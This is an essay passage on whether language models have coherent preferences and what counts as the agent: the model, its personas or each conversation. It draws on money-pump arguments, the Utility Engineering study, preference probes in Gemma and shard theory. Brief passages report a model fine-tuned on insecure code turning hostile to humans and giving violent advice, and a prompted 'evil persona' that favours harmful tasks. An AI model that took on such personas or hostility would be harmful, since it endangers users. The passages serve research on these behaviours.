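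Money-pump arguments could fill this gap, but they need assumptions of their own, and Thornley thinks they fail to establish completeness. There are two ways to lack a preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who is indifferent will choose the egg as soon as the seller adds a dollar to it, but someone with what Thornley calls a preferential gap may still have no preference. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

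A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering two swaps. The chooser first trades the egg and the dollar for the album, which it likes no less. It then trades the album for the egg alone, which it likes no less than the album, and ends up a dollar poorer. But its preferences didn't force it to make both swaps. It could have followed a rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It would then have kept the album, because it had already given up the egg with the dollar. Thornley shows that this rule never requires a chooser to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it will do later. Such a chooser avoids every money pump for completeness, even though no utility function can represent its preferences.

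One critic replied with a small theorem. If a system puts a price on every switch between possible states of the world, and no series of switches that ends where it began leaves the system paying overall, then its strict preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley accepts this, but ruling out cycles falls far short of showing that a system maximises expected utility, and putting a price on every switch already assumes complete preferences. The critic also replied that informal statements of theorems always leave out some assumptions, and that people had already questioned whether an AI system must have preferences about everything. The two ended up agreeing that a system with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Whether advanced systems will have complete preferences is still an open question that no theorem will answer.

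Thornley's point about foresight also applies to changing frames. A chooser that prefers A under one wording and B under another may foresee that, if it trades B for A now, the trader will reword the offer and it will buy B back. It can then refuse the first trade, because under either wording it would rather keep B than pay for both trades and end up with B again. So pressure to avoid losses need not make a capable system coherent, since the system could stop losing money while its preferences still depended on the wording.

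### Who bears the loss

A language model can't use this way out if the two trades take place in separate conversations, because it can't foresee the second trade when it makes the first. It also can't discover the reversal afterwards, so the first of Grace's routes is available only within a single conversation. The money, moreover, comes from the user or the company that lets the model trade, not from the model.

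People who lose money through a model still have a reason to change or replace it. Grace makes this point with an assistant that values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and less on other days. The assistant may be perfectly coherent, because the day can be part of what it values. But if its user wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball on any day, and the assistant buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better. Similarly, even if a model's prompt-dependent choices can be described as coherent by including the prompt in the outcome, a user with steady preferences will want to remove that dependence.

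Whether this affects the model depends on what its developer rewards. If a developer scored a model on its total profit from a thousand trades described in varied wordings, choices that reversed with the wording would lower the score, and training would tend to remove them. But if graders mark each answer separately, two opposite answers can both get full marks, so the contradiction doesn't lower the score. Training should therefore improve coherence most on questions with a right answer, which stays the same however the question is worded, and least where either answer is acceptable, as with the sonnet and the spreadsheet.

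In *Revealed Rationality*, the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews cites a result that fits this expectation. In 2025 Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and its forecasts became harder for a bettor to exploit, even though they had not rewarded consistency. Andrews also cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, in which models widely violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but did much better when they used additional reasoning. The forecasting result is encouraging for beliefs, but preferences between tasks can't be checked against later events as forecasts can.

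### What *Utility Engineering* measured

The main evidence that preferences themselves become more coherent comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 18 openly available models and 5 proprietary ones, all now well behind the leading models. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

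Each question presented two outcomes, labelled A and B, as observations about the world, and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer with just the letter. The researchers asked each question ten times in each order and pooled the twenty answers. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only 8,965, concentrating on pairs where the model's preference looked close or that involved outcomes they had rarely compared. They set aside other, randomly chosen pairs for testing.

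They then fitted a random utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and its utility on a given occasion follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose a kayak has mean 1.0 and variance 0.16, and a coffee mug has mean 0.5 and variance 0.09. The difference in means is 0.5, and the root of the summed variances is √0.25, also 0.5. Since Φ(1) is 0.84, the model should choose the kayak in about 17 of 20 answers. If both variances were four times as large, the chance would fall to Φ(0.5), or 69%. Under this formula the more probable choice is always the outcome with the higher mean, so a good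 fit requires that a single ranking account for most of the majority answers.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the models with a program that answered at random. The table shows the random program's results beside GPT-4o's, along with the correlation across models between each measure and MMLU scores.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers on held-out pairs that the fitted utilities predict | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
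| Average share of answers that go to the favoured outcome | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Chance of a cycle among three outcomes | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.79 (on a log scale) |

Mazeika and colleagues write that cycles fall below 1% for the largest models, but their figure for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5%. Cycles are rare in the more capable models by either figure. The fitted utilities also predict the models' choices far better than chance, so those choices are not mere noise.

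The second measure is a weaker test of completeness than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but the share of answers that go to one outcome can't distinguish indifference, which satisfies completeness, from a preferential gap, which doesn't. The chooser must reply with a letter in both cases.

A model can rank outcomes consistently without treating risk as expected utility requires, so the researchers added lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If $100 has utility 0.8 and nothing has utility −0.6, this lottery should have utility 0.1, the average of the two weighted by their probabilities. The gap between lotteries' measured utilities and these weighted averages was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.87). The same trend appeared, though less regularly, when models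 had to work out the probabilities themselves, such as the chance of each party winning the next US presidential election.

Another experiment tested whether models value some outcomes as means to an end. In one of twenty small scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of a promotion if he works hard for it and a 20% chance if he doesn't. A system that values the promotion should also value the hard work as a way to get it. More capable models' utilities fitted this pattern better, but only when the probabilities were realistic.

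Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. They compared each answer with the utilities they had fitted to the model's forced choices. The share of answers that named the outcome with the highest utility rose with MMLU scores (correlation 0.87) and passed 60% for the largest models.

Finally, they trained simple linear predictors to estimate an outcome's utility from some models' internal activations. The predictions were little better than chance for a model with one billion parameters, but they nearly matched the fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. This is relevant to Grace's insistence that coherence depends on more than outward behaviour, though a model may not use all the information that a predictor can extract from its activations.

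### Option order and indifference

Even GPT-4o sometimes answered "A" regardless of which outcome was listed first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it must pick a letter. For instance, GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car and the car over $1,000 in both orders, but when the choice was between the car and $3,000, it answered "A" both times. They also report that the fitted utilities predict much better when the two orders are pooled, which turns "always A" into an even split.

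The improved fit is weak evidence for indifference. If order effects come from a position bonus like the one Buchanan and Foster describe, pooling the orders will improve the fit whether or not the model is indifferent. The car example fits this explanation equally well, since such a bonus matters most between outcomes of similar value. Pooling can even hide a real preference. The model that mildly prefers the sonnet but always picks the first task would be classified as exactly indifferent.

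The two explanations lead to different predictions about small improvements and money pumps. An indifferent model should choose the money in both orders at $3,010. A model that keeps answering "A" at $3,010 and $3,100 has either an order bias or something like Thornley's preferential gap. An indifferent model also won't pay to exchange the car for $3,000, but a biased one may pay when the trader puts the offer in the favoured position. The amounts in the example are too far apart to show which explanation is right.

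Whatever the explanation, option order is a frame, and pooling removes its effect before coherence is measured. The pooled results are evidence of a fairly coherent ranking behind the order effects, but a trader could still exploit those effects. GPT-4o's average of 90.3% limits how common they can be. A pair that order alone decides contributes 50% to this average, so such pairs can make up at most about a fifth of the pairs averaged.

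Mazeika and colleagues tested other ways of presenting the question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, including seven languages, typing errors, different labels and long software logs placed before the question. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all of them. Later tests cast doubt on the claim that coherence increases with scale, and in *Revealed Rationality* Andrews calls the finding "contested".

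### Does a good fit amount to maximising utility?

Mazeika and colleagues summarise their finding as "AI outputs are shaped by utility maximization". Critics replied that the experiments show only that models answer simple questions consistently. In their view, a utility maximiser acts to bring about what it values, so the experiments should test whether one utility function predicts what a model does across very different tasks where its actions have consequences. The paper's open-ended questions don't test this, because asking which painting a model would save is another way of asking what it prefers. The paper describes its primary method as measuring stated preferences.

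A defender answered that the only way to get a language model to act is to ask it what to do, and that few people would name their own favourite 60% of the time without reflection. The second point has some merit, because a free answer can name any painting in the museum, which makes 60% agreement far above chance. But the agreement is between two kinds of statement, and we would need separate evidence to know how well either kind predicts what a model does.

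Another criticism is that the prompt presents two pieces of news and leaves the model to imagine the rest of the world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model which already believes that someone has cured cancer may put a low value on hearing so. They nevertheless used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. A critic who reran the comparison got a ratio of 5.9, which fell to 1.4 when the question stated who would be saved and who would die. A fitted utility function can therefore predict a model's answers well and still be a poor guide to what the model would choose in an actual dilemma.

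More capable models may also be more coherent because they have better learned a ranking that is common in human writing. Many of the comparisons have obvious answers, such as $500,000 over $10, and a model that knows more about the world will know more of them. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models are more alike, and suggest overlapping training data as a cause. If this explanation is right, the models would still be coherent, but their coherence wouldn't support the theory that a pressure to avoid losses produces it, or give much reason to expect coherence where the training text contains no common ranking.

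### What satisfying the axioms settles

Andrews asks what follows if a model passes tests of this kind. The theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage assume preferences over every conceivable lottery or act, but a tester has only a finite set of answers. In *Revealed Rationality* he turns to theorems that apply to finite sets. One is Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem about choices made within a budget.

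Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and four pears. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time it spends the full $10, though the other basket would have cost $8. Each purchase therefore reveals a preference for the basket it bought over the other, and no utility function on which more fruit is better can represent both choices. Afriat's theorem shows that such a function exists exactly when the choices contain no contradiction of this sort, either directly or through a chain of baskets.

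A tester can also measure how bad the contradiction is. If we count one basket as preferred to another only when the other would have cost less than 80% of the money spent, neither purchase shows a preference, so the contradiction disappears. The model's score is then 0.8, where 1 is full consistency. Andrews suggests that developers could use the shortfall, here 0.2, as a penalty in training. This would directly push the model towards consistency, which marking each answer separately does not do. He does not test the method on a model. A model trained this way might learn to be consistent about budgets but remain inconsistent elsewhere.

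A model that passes Afriat's test would pass any other test of utility maximisation applied to the same answers, but it may still fail on new ones. In a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5, an early and fairly weak model, averaged above 0.997 on this measure in four kinds of decision. But Andrews notes that the study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which leaves less room for contradictions to appear. Passing also doesn't identify the model's utility function, because many functions, good and bad, fit the same finite set of choices.

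The result also depends on which answers the tester groups together. Andrews counts contradictions between paraphrases as violations, so a model that is consistent only within each wording fails. But he recommends giving the model a single role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. When Mazeika and colleagues prompted a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A model could pass Andrews's tests in every one of these roles and have a different utility function in each.

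## The view that the agent is the persona or the conversation, not the model

A model that ranks outcomes one way when playing Bernie Sanders and another way when playing Donald Trump has no single utility function. Two people with those rankings wouldn't share one either, but we would still call each of them an agent. So if a model's preferences differ between personas or conversations but are stable within each, someone who thinks agents need stable preferences can apply that requirement to the persona or conversation instead of the model. On this view, the agent pursuing goals is a character the model produces, or the model's activity within one conversation, and the model itself isn't an agent.

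### From simulators to persona selection

The idea spread through "Simulators", a 2022 essay by janus on the forum LessWrong. It describes a model trained only to predict text as a simulator that can generate a vast range of characters to fit the text so far. Researchers at Anthropic explain why predicting text would require simulating characters. In one of their examples, Linda asks her friend David for a reference, and David must choose between helping her and protecting his own ambitions. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them wants, as an author would.

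In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar proposal about chatbots in the journal *Nature*. As Goldstein summarises it, a model has no fixed psychology of its own and plays different characters in different contexts. This would explain why preferences change with the prompt, but it doesn't yet identify an agent. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that one could read the simulator picture as denying that there are any individuals here, since the model is quite unlike an agent and the characters are fleeting.

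According to the "persona selection model", which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic published in 2026, post-training makes a model more likely to play the helpful assistant without deleting its other characters. If so, the same character appears in most conversations with much the same values. That makes the assistant a more plausible owner of stable preferences than a character who appears only once.

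### An agent for each conversation

Goldstein's cycle of preferences needs three separate conversations. If the model answers all three questions in one conversation, its context includes its earlier answers, so it can make the later ones consistent with them. For example, if A and B are mutually exclusive, a model that has put the chance of A at 30% and of B at 40%, and is certain of the rules of probability, can only answer 70% when the user asks for the chance of "A or B".

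The same can happen with preferences. In Goldstein's example, the model gave probability .4 to the ranking sonnet, recipe, spreadsheet and .2 to each of three others. Suppose it now discards every ranking that conflicts with an answer it has already given. It first picks the sonnet over the recipe, which leaves two rankings:

- sonnet, recipe, spreadsheet, now with probability 2/3;
- spreadsheet, sonnet, recipe, now with probability 1/3.

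The model therefore picks the recipe over the spreadsheet. This leaves only the first ranking, so it must pick the sonnet over the spreadsheet, although it would have picked the spreadsheet in a new conversation. A trader who stays in one conversation can't keep the swaps going either. The model still pays a dollar to exchange the sonnet for the spreadsheet, but the remaining rankings then favour the spreadsheet over the recipe by two to one, so it refuses to exchange the spreadsheet for the recipe.

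Goldstein concludes that nothing in principle prevents coherence within a conversation, and suggests that each context may create its own agent, which disappears when another context replaces it. He doesn't claim that current models revise their answers this coherently.

The agent's preferences would then depend on which question came first. If the user in this example opens by asking about the spreadsheet and the sonnet, the agent prefers the spreadsheet. If the user opens with either of the other questions, it prefers the sonnet. The order of the questions gives the agent no reason to value one task more than the other.

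This is why Goldstein compares context agents to resolute choosers. In decision theory, a resolute chooser makes a choice and later acts consistently with it, even if its later preferences favour something else. For example, a resolute chooser might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Having chosen A over B and B over C, it stays with A when offered C. Goldstein leaves open how to describe a model that does this. Its early choices may give it coherent desires for the rest of the conversation, or its desires may remain incoherent while the record of past choices stops the conflicting ones from taking effect.

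The two descriptions predict the same choices in an ordinary conversation, but they should predict different ones if the user asks the model to disregard its earlier answers. Coherent desires should mostly survive that request, while desires that only the record of earlier answers had suppressed should reappear. It might also help to check whether the model's internal valuation of the sonnet rises after it first chooses the sonnet. Goldstein raises the same question about people when he asks whether someone who bets coherently only when they remember their earlier bets has rational beliefs and desires.

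### Three ways to count minds

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He argues that these are virtual entities bound to a conversation's memory, not models or hardware. Hardware is a poor candidate because companies often spread one conversation over several servers and run many conversations on each server. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one character.

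Beckmann and Butlin defend three candidates for what the agent is. A virtual instance is the model as it runs one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. An instance-persona is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active. A model-persona is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce behaviour whenever a given persona is active, in any conversation.

Suppose one model runs 1,000 conversations that all start with the default assistant. Halfway through 100 of them, the character becomes "Aura", Chalmers's name for a persona that claims to be conscious and that some users report eliciting over many exchanges.

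| View | Number of minds | What happens when the assistant becomes Aura |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | 1,000 | One mind changes its character |
| Instance-persona | 1,100 | One mind ends and a new one begins |
| Model-persona | 2 | One mind stops acting in that conversation and another takes over |

The case for treating the virtual instance as the agent rests on how a model uses its context. For each token, the model stores vectors at every layer, and later computations retrieve information from them. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the 101st, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens. Some of these links carry something like an intention. For example, when a user asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the new line and influenced each word leading up to the rhyme.

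Beckmann and Butlin use this to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks nothing links one step of a conversation to the next except the transcript and the similarity of the weights. Their answer is weaker than it looks, because the transcript and the weights together determine these links. When a conversation moves to another server, the company usually rebuilds the stored vectors by running the model over the transcript, and the result is almost identical. But coherence only requires later choices to take account of earlier ones, and they can do that whether Birch's description or theirs is right.

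The links matter more when a company switches models during a conversation. The new model has to build its own vectors from the transcript, and it may plan a different rhyme. Chalmers thinks the same quasi-agent continues because the thread of the conversation does, while Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over.

Requiring agents to be coherent gives a reason to count more than one agent within some conversations. Users can turn an assistant into a character with opposite values partway through a conversation, for instance by giving it examples of reckless financial advice. No single set of preferences will then fit the whole conversation, though one may fit each part. Supporters of the virtual instance can respond with the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people regard him as one person throughout.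 Beckmann and Butlin reply that a continuous body matters a lot for humans but little for language models. They have more difficulty with the objection that the new persona can use everything the old one stored, so a new mind would begin already connected to someone else's memories.

One of their experiments also suggests that a persona lasts partly because of what the model has stored from the conversation. They gave Qwen 3 32B a transcript in which it had become Aura, then shifted the stored vectors for its own past replies towards the default assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a language model with the edit and a "ghost in the machine" without it. They describe the result as preliminary.

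A different intuition supports the model-persona view. If a user's account is deleted and they coax the same model back into being Aura, they seem to have recovered, to some extent, the character they knew. But the two Auras share no memories, and two running at once could believe contradictory things about the news, so a single mind would have to consist of many separate branches. The view also has an odd result in the limiting case where developers train every persona but the assistant out of a model. The model would then have one mind, and would itself again be a plausible agent.

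### One preference mechanism under seven personas

If personas have preferences of their own, something inside the model should change when the persona does. Gilg and colleagues, who include Beckmann and Butlin, looked for it in Gemma-3-27B, from Google, and Qwen-3.5-122B, from Alibaba. They fitted a utility to each of 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, maths problems and requests for harmful help. They then trained a linear probe, a predictor like those of Mazeika and colleagues, on the model's activations when it has finished reading the task:

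estimated utility = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. They call w the preference vector. On tasks held back from training, the estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics absent from the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe that used a separate program's encoding of the task text did worse on both tests, so the preference vector seems to reflect more than what a task is about.

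It might still only record what the default assistant likes. To test this, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and gave Gemma conversations in which it had already complied. Gemma's scores for the harmful versions were on average 4.52 lower than for the harmless ones with the default assistant, but 1.15 higher when a prompt made it Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The probe on the text encoding scored the harmful versions lower in both cases (by 3.23 and 1.01), so the conversation's content doesn't easily explain the reversal.

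The reversal was clean only in Gemma, and only at the end of the model's reply. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the gap shrank under the evil persona but didn't change sign.

Gilg and colleagues also tested how well the preference vector transfers between seven personas in Gemma: the default assistant, the evil persona, Aura, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. The assistant's utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the evil persona's, so a probe that perfectly tracked the assistant's tastes would score −0.146 on the evil persona. The probe trained on the assistant scored +0.243, a weak prediction that accounts for about 6% of the variation but has the right sign. In all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona, the probe did better than the correlation between their utilities would suggest.

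To check whether the model uses this information, the researchers added the preference vector to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for another while the model read both. Between the strongest push against a task and the strongest push towards it, the share of answers choosing that task rose from about .01 to .99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Under the six prompted personas, the share rose from about .05 to .95 on average. The researchers could also make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which is evidence that the vector does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. The same method did not produce a comparable effect in Qwen.

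These results suggest that, in Gemma, a representation of how good each task is for the current persona helps determine which words become probable. This is relevant to Goldstein's claim that nothing like desire comes between a language model's internal representations and its output.

### What a shared mechanism shows about the agent

Results from Gilg and colleagues are mild evidence against the view that every persona is a mask worn by a single hidden agent. If that agent had preferences of its own, probes trained on different personas might all lean towards them. Instead, the probes leaned towards whichever persona they had been trained on. After controlling for the test persona's own utilities, the researchers found that the probes' predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and at 0.29 with the assistant's. When they also controlled for the training persona,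 the remaining pattern resembled the mathematician persona's preferences slightly more than the assistant's. They found no clear sign of preferences that stay the same beneath every persona. The evidence is only mild because a hidden agent's preferences might not show up in choices between tasks, or in what a linear probe can detect.

We can't infer the number of agents from the shared mechanism. Two people may use the same brain regions to weigh their options and want opposite things, and one person may want different things at twenty and at sixty while using the same regions. The results make it less likely that the assistant keeps its usual valuations while it pretends to be evil, because in Gemma those valuations appear to change. But they don't rule out pretence, since an actor might use the mechanism behind their own wants to work out what a character wants.

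Shared mechanisms are awkward for the model-persona view. If a mind is a set of mechanisms, and the assistant and the evil persona use many of the same ones, their minds overlap heavily. Beckmann and Butlin can say that each persona opens up different routes through the shared mechanisms, but then the minds are separate only to a degree.

The sharing may also be less extensive than the tests with prompts suggest. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of prompting it, the assistant's probe could not predict the sadist's preferences (−0.10), nor could the sadist's probe predict the assistant's (0.05). *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, even when the personas are prompted. Separate mechanisms would make it easier to tell the minds apart, though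 a person whose brain reorganised after an injury wouldn't become two people for that reason.

### Does dividing finely enough make anything coherent?

A model that is offered a sonnet and a spreadsheet task and always picks whichever is listed first looks incoherent, but we could describe it as two agents with opposite preferences, where the order of the tasks determines which one appears. If we keep dividing the model this way, every prompt gets its own agent, and an agent that makes only one choice can't contradict itself. A coherence requirement would then exclude nothing, just as it would if we counted every change of wording as a change in the options.

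According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and the philosopher Harvey Lederman guard against this by requiring that the beliefs and desires we ascribe be fairly simple and predict behaviour well, and that we not divide the system too finely. The lover of sonnets fails this test because a simpler description, "it picks the first task", predicts all the same behaviour.

The evil persona is much more useful for predicting behavior. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to express hostility to humans and give violent advice when asked unrelated questions. Other researchers trained models on bad medical advice or on extreme sports and found that the internal changes were highly correlated. So someone who learns from the code a model writes that this persona is active can predict a good deal about what the model will say on other subjects.

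Beckmann and Butlin would count only characters like this one, which a model tends to fall into and resists leaving. They see partial evidence for three: the assistant, the evil persona and Aura. When a model plays Charles Darwin, they regard that as a shallow role on top of a persona. They draw on a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 characters and found that a few dimensions captured most of the differences in the models' activations. In Gemma, four accounted for 70% of the variation. Having so few dimensions makes the range of characters manageable, but it doesn't show that the characters fall into separate groups, which the model-persona view seems to require.

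This strictness makes it harder to defend coherence by appealing to personas. The brisk accountant who prefers the spreadsheet is probably a role like Darwin, and the mathematician and the slacker may be too. If so, the default assistant and the accountant are one agent with conflicting preferences. Counting every prompted role as a separate agent removes the conflict, but it creates nearly as many agents as prompts. Neither choice resolves the conflict when the default assistant reverses its answer because the tasks are in a different order, since the persona is the same both times.

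The conversation view handles that case too easily, because the two orders occur in separate conversations and so belong to separate agents, each of which has made only one choice. To test whether the agent of a conversation has stable preferences, a user would have to present the same choice several times within that conversation, in different words and orders. Even then, the answers might agree only because the model had copied its first one.

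## The view that coherence is the wrong test of agency

If a model is split into enough small agents, each of them is coherent, and a coherence requirement excludes nothing. Rohin Shah raises the same worry about whole systems, because some utility function fits whatever a system does. Other critics argue that a system can pursue goals without one fixed goal behind everything it does. If both points hold, coherence is neither sufficient nor necessary for agency, and the instability of language models does not settle whether they are agents.

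### A utility function for a toy

Take a toy that beeps on every second press of a button. Let h be its history, meaning every press and beep so far, and let a be what it does at the next press, which is either to beep or to stay silent. Now define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the toy would do a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over four presses, the toy stays silent, beeps, stays silent and beeps again, which earns 4 points. Every other series of responses earns fewer, so the toy maximises U. The same method gives a utility function that a dripping tap maximises.

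The function needs to change if the toy's responses can affect how long it lasts. Suppose any beep drains the battery. The toy then stops after two presses with 2 points, but it could have earned 3 by staying silent at the second press and lasting long enough to beep at the fourth. Awarding points only until the toy first departs from its actual pattern fixes this. A toy that stays silent at the second press then gets 1 point in total, so the actual pattern again scores highest.

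This is all consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A chooser that knows exactly what each act will lead to faces no lotteries, so the axioms require little more than a complete and transitive ranking. A ranking that puts the actual history first and ties all the others is complete and transitive.

Goldstein's model, which pays three dollars to get back the task it started with, passes the coherence test as easily as the toy does if we suppose that it likes that exact series of trades. People do have preferences over histories, so this is less of a cheat than it sounds. As Grace points out, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't fallen for a money pump.

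So the bare existence of a utility function can't be sufficient for agency, unless the toy and the tap are agents too.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Defenders of coherence reply that a utility function can be found for any behavior only if whole histories count as outcomes. Suppose we decide beforehand that only the task and the money matter, and that more money is better. Then no utility function represents the trades of Goldstein's model, since it ends with the same task and less money. Limited resources often make such a decision natural. A bacterium searching for food has little energy to spare, so swimming back and forth between two patches without eating is a waste, even if some utility function rewards it.

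Shah accepts this. He claims that the theorems don't supply the assumption about outcomes, so anyone who argues from coherence to goals has to defend it separately. Sometimes they can, for instance when developers reward a model for how a whole task turns out.

The definition of an outcome can also be too restrictive. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, no utility function over them can represent someone who pays a debt because of a promise she made last year, when the snapshot would look the same without the promise. Similarly, the default assistant's choice of the sonnet conflicts with the accountant's choice of the spreadsheet only if the outcome excludes which character does the work. A tester who calls the model incoherent has therefore assumed that its preferences may not depend on the character.

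### Preferences inside the system

Grace replied to Shah that coherence concerns a system's internal preferences as well as its outward behaviour, and she illustrated this with the two parked cars.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximiser in this sense. Grace comes closest to defining internal preferences in a footnote, writing that they tend to produce actions favouring certain outcomes "across a range of circumstances". Ngo objected that this again defines preferences by behaviour, which leaves the definition open to Shah's argument.

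Ngo is right about the definition, but it does rule some things out. The toy's beeps don't favour any outcome beyond the beeps themselves, however we arrange its surroundings. A language model's liking for sonnets would be a borderline case, since it favours an outcome in some circumstances and disappears in others. Grace's side can also now cite something more definite from research on models' internals. The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma is a decent candidate for an internal preference, but the values it assigns change with the persona, so it doesn't show that the model is a coherent maximiser.

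Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. Real people also die after enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. A commenter replied that a rigorous points system would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might, but thought it would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and tissues. By analogy, a utility function may summarise a model's choices well but be of little use for understanding how the model makes them.

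According to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), Ngo's own earlier account, from 2020, included coherence among the features of a goal-directed system, along with self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale and flexibility.

### Values that depend on context

In the post *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod disputes the idea that coherence is necessary. Informally, a strongly coherent system has terminal goals that never change. More formally, its decisions come close to maximising the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states". DragonGod argues that no animal is strongly coherent and that deep learning is unlikely to produce a system that is.

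The alternative comes from shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how learning produces values. In this account, values are "contextual influences on decision making". A value affects choices in the situations that activate it, and rewards strengthen or weaken it.

The sonnet model might have two values, craft and usefulness. Suppose the sonnet scores 3 for craft and 1 for usefulness, while the spreadsheet scores 1 and 2. The default prompt activates craft fully and usefulness at half strength, so the sonnet wins by 3.5 to 2. The accountant prompt activates usefulness fully and craft at one-fifth strength, so the spreadsheet wins by 2.2 to 1.6. The choice reverses although neither value has changed.

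DragonGod's main evidence comes from mammals. Evolution selected their ancestors for reproduction, yet mammals value play, friendship and love for their own sake. This is good evidence that selection for one objective doesn't have to produce a creature devoted to that objective. It is weaker evidence against a single utility function, because one function can give weight to both play and friendship. DragonGod describes the whole case as low-confidence speculation.

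One commenter on the post thinks that goal-directedness and context-dependent values are compatible. On this view, an agent becomes more coherent as its values interfere less with one another. It will resolve the conflicts it cares about, but it has no reason to become a maximiser in every context, since so large a change would conflict with its existing values. DragonGod makes a similar point by asking whether the reader would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of one simple function. Others answered that people who refuse the pill might still build a maximiser. That may be true, but it doesn't show that such agents must be coherent themselves.

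A harder problem for context-dependent values is distinguishing them from mere biases. A model's tendency to favor whichever task comes first also depends on context and affects its decisions, but few people would call it a value. The natural answer is that a value, unlike this tendency, steers towards some outcome. This answer requires a test for steering that doesn't assume coherence, and several exist.

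### Adapting when actions have different effects

On the definition that Kenton and colleagues propose, an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for acting, if its actions affected the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability

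0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters change the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start going left. It should also switch if they make the ice so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

Suppose a further experiment makes the mouse equally likely to be fed on either side. The mouse should then stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. It should respond to changes in the cheese's location only while its choices affect whether it gets the cheese. By contrast, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the flow, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

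The sonnet model can take a similar test. Its prompt stays the same, except for an added line saying that the office will assign it whichever task it doesn't choose. If the default assistant wants to write the sonnet, it should now answer "spreadsheet", while the accountant should answer "sonnet". If both switch, both pass. Their opposite preferences don't count against them, because prompt-dependence changes what the model steers towards without making it any less of an agent. A model that simply picks the first task will keep picking it and fail.

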